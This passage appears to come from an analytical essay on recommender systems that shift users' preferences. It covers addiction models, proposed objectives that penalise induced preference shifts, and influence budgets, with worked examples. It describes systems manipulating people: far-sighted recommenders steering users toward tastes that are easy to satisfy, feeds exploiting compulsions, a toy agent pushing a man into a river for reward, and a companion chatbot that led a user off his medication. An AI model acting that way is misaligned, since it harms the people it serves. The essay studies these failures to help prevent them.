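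The remaining option is to compare her with the person she would have become without the system. Nobody can observe that person, but an operator can estimate the average effect by keeping a random group of people off the system. The tutor fails this test too if the comparison is with having no tutor. *Constructive Alignment* suggests choosing a baseline that suits the setting, such as a human tutor for an educational app, and acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction. Under that baseline, a system that helped a heavy drinker stop would count as a large influence, while one that left her alone would look harmless.

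A user's preferences about her own preferences are therefore the most useful of these tests, but she should state them before the system has had much chance to change them. A comparison with people who haven't used the system should serve as a check.

### The case for deferring to choice

Perhaps nobody should second-guess the user's choices. In their 1988 theory of rational addiction, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy assumed that people foresee how using something today will change what they get out of it later, and plan accordingly. Under this theory, an addict can be unhappy and still be making the best choice available to her.

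Suppose using a feed is worth 2 a week to someone. If she quits, she faces four weeks worth −10 each, then 3 a week from then on. With a weekly discount factor γ, quitting is better only if γ is above about 0.98. A person patient enough to meet that threshold quits, a less patient one keeps using the feed, and each makes the right choice given her own preferences. Banning the feed would make the less patient person worse off. On this view, a preference shift needs no remedy if the person saw it coming, as someone who signs up for Spanish lessons does.

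The phone-use experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song counts against the theory. People who plan this way should have cut down before the payments began and had no use for a tool that restricts their future choices. But participants hardly cut down in advance, and most of those offered the tool used it. Deferring to people's choices is still reasonable when their self-control problems add only a few minutes of use a day. The case for deferring is weakest when a feed's operator can measure the effects of heavy use on users and the users can't.

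### Two systems in one user

If people sometimes use an app more than they planned to, its operator needs a model in which that can happen. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a user with an impulsive system and a reflective one. After each item, the impulsive system takes her straight to the next with probability p, the content's "moreishness". Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item with probability q. An item is worth v on average while the reflective system is interested, and whatever else she could be doing is worth W.

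Her expected net benefit S and the expected length T of a visit are

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each equation covers the time when she wants to be there, and the second covers the time after she has lost interest. If S would be negative, she stays away. The table uses invented values, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
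|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who sees only the length of visits would count both middle rows as the same success, but the user's benefit has risen in one case and fallen by four fifths in the other. In the last row, she quits abruptly after a long period of rising engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

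This analysis assumes that the operator sincerely wants to make users happy. The harm comes from treating behaviour as a record of what people want, so a kind company could cause it as well as a greedy one. Moreishness, the pull to keep consuming, is not always bad. If the more tempting items are also more valuable, a user's benefit can rise for a while before it falls.

### Signals from the reflective side

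The simplest extra signal is how long people meant to stay. In the third row, she wanted 10 items and watched 14. The excess of 4 equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimizing this regretted use, because it is also zero when nobody opens the app.

Asking people how satisfied they are after a visit is less reliable than it seems. The more persistent system accounts for most of the time in a long visit. In the third row q is larger than p, so the longest visits are mainly ones she wanted. By their equations, her average benefit is 0.5 after a visit of one item, −0.3 after ten and 4.4 after thirty. In a survey, she would report being happiest after the longest visits, although moreishness had destroyed most of the feed's value.

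People's responses to design changes can also suggest which use is impulsive. If a feed suggests a break and many people leave at once, they were probably staying on impulse. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably better at making people want more. Longer visits by fewer people are another warning sign. All these inferences depend on a guess about how the design change affects people, which can't be confirmed from the logs alone.

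Anwar and colleagues use the difference between choosing and rating. They give each item an enrichment value u, which is what the person really wants from it, and a temptation value v, which is its immediate appeal. Her choices and her ratings then depend on different mixtures:

choice score = λ_C u + (1 − λ_C)v
rating score = λ_F u + (1 − λ_F)v

They assume that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people reflect more when rating something than when picking it. Suppose λ_C is 0.4 and λ_F is 0.8. A video with a choice score of 6.2 and a rating score of 3.4 must then have u = 2 and v = 9. Another video, with a choice score of 5 and a rating score of 7, must have u = 8 and v = 3. People would click on the first video even though the second is four times as enriching.

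Recommending only the most enriching items doesn't work either, because people may not choose them. One of the researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. Their recommender therefore weighs both how enriching an item is and how likely the person is to choose it over the alternatives. It may be best to recommend nothing to a student who should be revising.

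The method outperformed the alternatives in simulations and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, but neither test can show whether it makes people better off. Its estimates also depend on the assumption about ratings, and a user who gives a thumbs-up seconds after a flattering reply may not have reflected much. Anwar and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, in which Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users were more satisfied with political tweets chosen according to their stated preferences than with those chosen for engagement.

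Users could also try to correct the system themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models someone whose reflective system decides whether to start on an item and whose impulsive system decides how long she continues. Say she wants calm music for work, worth 10 to her, while the app prefers to play her favourite singer, who is worth 8 but keeps her listening twice as long. She can teach the app by refusing the singer. If most other listeners encourage the app to play the singer, this pays off only if she looks ahead more than

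r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10/2 = 5 steps.

Someone less patient will go along with the app. A button for expressing disinterest, which takes her 1 unit of effort to use, lowers the patience required to 3.5 steps, because she can show the app what she doesn't want without giving up all the music in the meantime. This is encouraging for designers, though the model assumes that the app already knows how each type of listener behaves. The button also leaves the work to users, and those with the weakest self-control are the least likely to do it.

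### Penalizing the shift

Other proposals change what the optimizer is trained to do. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first train a network on records of what people saw and what they chose, so that it predicts how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then train the recommender to maximize

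r(u_t) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(u_t^random),

where r(u) is how much a person with preferences u would value the item she chose. The formula scores every item three times: by her current preferences, by her initial ones and by those she would have developed with a feed that picked at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count. A recommender that makes her love something her other selves would hate gains on the first score and loses on the other two.

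They tested this on simulated users, over ten recommendations each, with the three scores weighted equally.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks many steps ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender shifted users toward tastes that were easy to satisfy, and it showed them things that, on balance, they would not have wanted before the shift. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which is more than the "slightly lower engagement" the paper describes and enough for a company to notice.

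For these results, the recommender had full access to the simulated users. When the researchers trained it on their learned model of preference change instead, the penalized version did almost as well. The learned model was much less accurate for the dangerous, unpenalized version, estimating that it would score 7.17 across the three measures when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the two versions correctly, so an operator could use such a model to choose between designs but not to certify that one was safe.

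To work on a real feed, the method would need a correct account of how preferences produce choices and a way to estimate preferences that nobody observes. The random feed is also a questionable baseline. If most of a catalogue is gossip, a random feed will show mostly gossip, and the tastes it produces are no more natural than any others. Ashton and Franklin also object to penalizing every departure from a baseline, because people welcome some of them.

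The penalty has a more serious problem when a feed is compulsive. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" stand for whatever drives behaviour at the moment. If a person arrives with a strong pull towards a feed she gets little pleasure from, the model records that pull as a strong preference, and the penalty then protects it from change.

### Ignoring gains that pass through the person

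Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the reason for changing people and leave the change itself unpenalized. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's preferences are an example. An ordinary system chooses the action a that maximizes E[U(a, Z(a))], where Z(a) is how the delicate part develops after that action. Theirs maximizes

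E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where ā is a default action. The system gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by altering Z.

In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a man is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short path. Under the new objective, the agent calculates its rewards as though he were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

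Everitt and colleagues' earlier proposal to reward predicted clicks is the special case in which Z stays fixed at its present value. Designers can also let Z follow a rule for how preferences usually develop, or simulate how it would develop under a trusted recommender.

To use this objective, designers must observe people's preferences at least in part, draw a correct diagram of what causes what, and decide which parts of a person are delicate. No experiment can measure the quantity in the objective beyond a single step, so designers also need a simulation they trust.

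Removing the incentive doesn't stop the influence, as Farquhar and colleagues found when they returned to the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. All three versions of the objective slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but the drift continued. Users in that simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that picked at random changed their interests. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that influence without a purpose rarely does harm. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they press at random. Whether tastes are stable in this sense is an empirical question, and they were not in the example of politics and sport.

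The experiment also explains why moving learners between copies of the environment had failed in that simulation. The moves reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but they later made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people more of the same kind of content.

This objective makes the tutor worse at teaching. A good teacher chooses some lessons because they will make the student more interested, but a system that isn't rewarded for increasing her interest has no reason to choose them.

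A feed can still exploit a compulsion that already exists. Suppose one notification has a learned value of 0.6 and a normal gain of 1, while another has a learned value of 0.4 and a gain that past use has raised to 2. Multiplying value by gain gives pulls of 0.6 and 0.8, so a system trained only on the next click will send the second. Holding the user's preferences at their present state doesn't prevent this, because it also preserves the raised gain. Short-horizon training doesn't prevent it either, because it removes most of the reward for creating a compulsion but none of the reward for exploiting one.

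### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that systems will change people and tries to limit how much. It compares a person's expected preferences θ under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The function d measures the gap Δ(t) between people's preferences and the baseline at time t. The system may act only in ways that keep the sum of all the gaps within a budget, Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and each gap within a cap, Δ(t) ≤ δ_max. The budget is meant to limit the total influence, and the cap is meant to limit its speed. Designers would need to measure preferences repeatedly, estimate the baseline and choose both limits. The paper offers no values for the limits and no test.

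The paper describes δ_max as the largest single step allowed, but its formula caps the total distance from the baseline. If the cap is 0.05 and a feed raises someone's taste for very short videos by 0.02 a week, each step is under the cap, but the feed breaks the rule in the third week, when the total reaches 0.06. To limit the speed of change, the formula would have to compare each distance from the baseline with the one before it.

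The budget has a similar flaw. If a tutor shifts a student's tastes by 0.04 in the first week and then does nothing more, every later week adds another 0.04 to the sum, and a budget of 1 runs out after 25 weeks. Because the sum depends on how long the influence lasts as well as how large it is, a lasting love of Spanish uses up more of the budget than a passing craze, even though lasting influence is what good teachers hope for.

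Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss large effects. In the opinion model by Rossi and colleagues, a reader's opinion ended up at 0.60 or −0.30, depending on which side the news site came to favour, and at 0.15 with random news. If the first two outcomes were equally likely, their average would also be 0.15, and the measured influence would be zero. Measuring how far each outcome is from the random-news result, and then averaging those distances, would fix this.

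The paper also adds one constraint that limits the conflict between a person's short-term wants and her longer-term commitments, and another that forbids making her factual beliefs less accurate. The limit on conflict would help most with the woman's two apps, because both moved her values equally far from where they were in January, but only the feed gave her urges that conflicted with her plans.

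### Separating liking, wanting and endorsement

Every remedy here needs some measure of what a person prefers, and most infer it from her behaviour. The addiction models suggest that behavioural measures combine how much she likes the feed, how strongly she wants it and whether she endorses using it. An operator could measure these three things separately, but none of the studies above tests this proposal as a way of deciding which influence to limit.

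The operator could measure liking by asking people at random moments how much they enjoyed the clip they just saw. It could measure wanting with the button-press test, first with the feed's badge visible and then with it hidden. To measure endorsement, it could ask people on a day when they haven't opened the app how much they would like to use it next week, then offer them a limit that is hard to override and see who accepts.

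Suppose use has risen from 5 minutes a day to 40. The three measures would help distinguish cases that look the same in the log.

| Wanting | Liking | Endorsement | Likely explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Yes | Ordinary learning, as with a good tutor | Leave it alone |
| Up | Up | No | A guilty pleasure | Offer limits and breaks |
| Up | Unchanged | No | Wanting that has separated from liking | Remove the cues and stop optimizing for return visits |
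| Unchanged | Unchanged | No | Habit | Interrupt the routine, for example by turning off autoplay |

These explanations are only likely. Someone who opens a feed more often because she is lonely may want it more without liking it more, and her loneliness might be what needs addressing. People can also be wrong to endorse an influence, as when someone approves of a companion chatbot that has led him to stop taking his medication. Comparing users with a randomly assigned group that doesn't have the system would show whether the system had changed what people endorse.

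These measurements would be expensive for one person, but a platform could easily afford them. Questioning one in 10,000 of Kuaishou's 400 million daily users would give 40,000 answers a day, enough to compare two versions of a feed and to study heavy users separately, since an average would hide their problems. A paired recommender could use the same measures to identify which long sessions to discourage, and an audit for steering could use them to distinguish a user who has become hooked from one whose feed has improved.

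The operator should not train the system on these measures. A system rewarded for endorsement would have an incentive to change what people endorse, just as one rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change what they click. OpenAI weakened its check on the GPT-4o update by using a training signal as part of the check.
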